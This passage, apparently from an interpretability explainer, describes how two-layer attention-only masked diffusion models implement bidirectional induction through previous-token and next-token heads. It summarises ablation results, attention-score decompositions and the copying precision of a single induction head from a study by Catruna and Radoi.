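Q-composition can also carry information about tokens, and it has to in masked diffusion models. These models produce text by filling in hidden tokens, and they can attend to both sides of each gap. Every hidden position contains the same mask token, so an induction head can't use that token to determine what to match.

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained attention-only diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with one, two and three layers. Both kinds had 16 heads of 32 dimensions per layer and learned from the same educational web pages. The researchers measured induction as the gain in the correct token's log-probability when the test text contains a repetition. One-layer models of both kinds gained almost nothing, while two- and three-layer models improved suddenly, mostly between steps 8,000 and 24,000.

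Suppose a text contains X A Y and, elsewhere, X and Y with a hidden token between them. In the first layer of the diffusion model, a previous-token head writes X at both A and the hidden position, and a next-token head writes Y at both. Induction heads in the second layer then compare what the same first-layer head wrote at the two positions, and copy A to the hidden position. X A Y can come before or after the hidden position.

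This circuit combines Q- and K-composition. Catruna and Radoi checked this by splitting each induction head's attention score into terms, one for each pair of query source and key source. The term in which the same neighbour head supplied both contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and no other term reached 2.4. They obtained these results after removing layer normalisation from the trained models and briefly training them further.

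All three two-layer diffusion runs had the same organisation:

| Run | Gain, source before / after the gap | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head | Induction heads | Their attention to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.59 / 3.70 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 4 | 0.25–0.42 |
| B | 3.54 / 3.82 | 2.07 | 1.62 | 4 | 0.25–0.43 |
| C | 3.88 / 3.84 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 4 | 0.34–0.56 |

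A gain of 3.59 means the repetition typically makes the correct token about 36 times as likely. The next-highest head in any run put about 0.03 of its attention on the source.

The two neighbour heads can also support different answers. When one earlier passage matched only the left neighbour and another matched only the right, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the next-token head did the opposite.

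The simplest circuit is incomplete here too. The gain was 2.28 with one matching neighbour on each side of the gap and 4.29 with two on each side. Weaker first-layer heads attend two positions away in either direction, similar to the extra backward-looking heads in the corrected 2021 diagram and attn-only-2l. Removing one of these heads caused a drop of 0.4 to 0.7, compared with about 2 for a head that attends to an immediate neighbour.

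The diffusion models were better at induction than the next-token models only when they could see the neighbours on both sides. With only the left neighbours visible, the two-layer diffusion models gained 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the matching next-token models. The researchers analysed the weights of only the diffusion models, so for the next-token models the study confirms the induction behaviour and the need for two layers, but not the circuit that produces it.

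### One token in five

Catruna and Radoi also examined copying in one representative induction head. A plot of its OV circuit for 26 random tokens shows a clear diagonal. Over the whole vocabulary, however, the circuit gives the source token the highest score for only about one token in five. This is still far above chance, but most of the errors aren't visible in the small plot.

The bottleneck described in *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* may not be the cause. The rough estimate used for the ARENA model's wider heads assumes random embeddings. Applied to a 32-dimensional head, it gives an increase of about 5.7 standard deviations in a token's own logit and only about 4.2 in the strongest competitor's. Near-duplicate tokens may also lower the figure.

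The model may still copy reliably because it adds the outputs of its four induction heads. If each head were right for 20% of tokens, with equally strong signals and independent random errors, two heads together would be right for about 70% and all four for about 99%. The one-in-five figure describes the precision of a single head, and the researchers give no accuracy for the combined heads.
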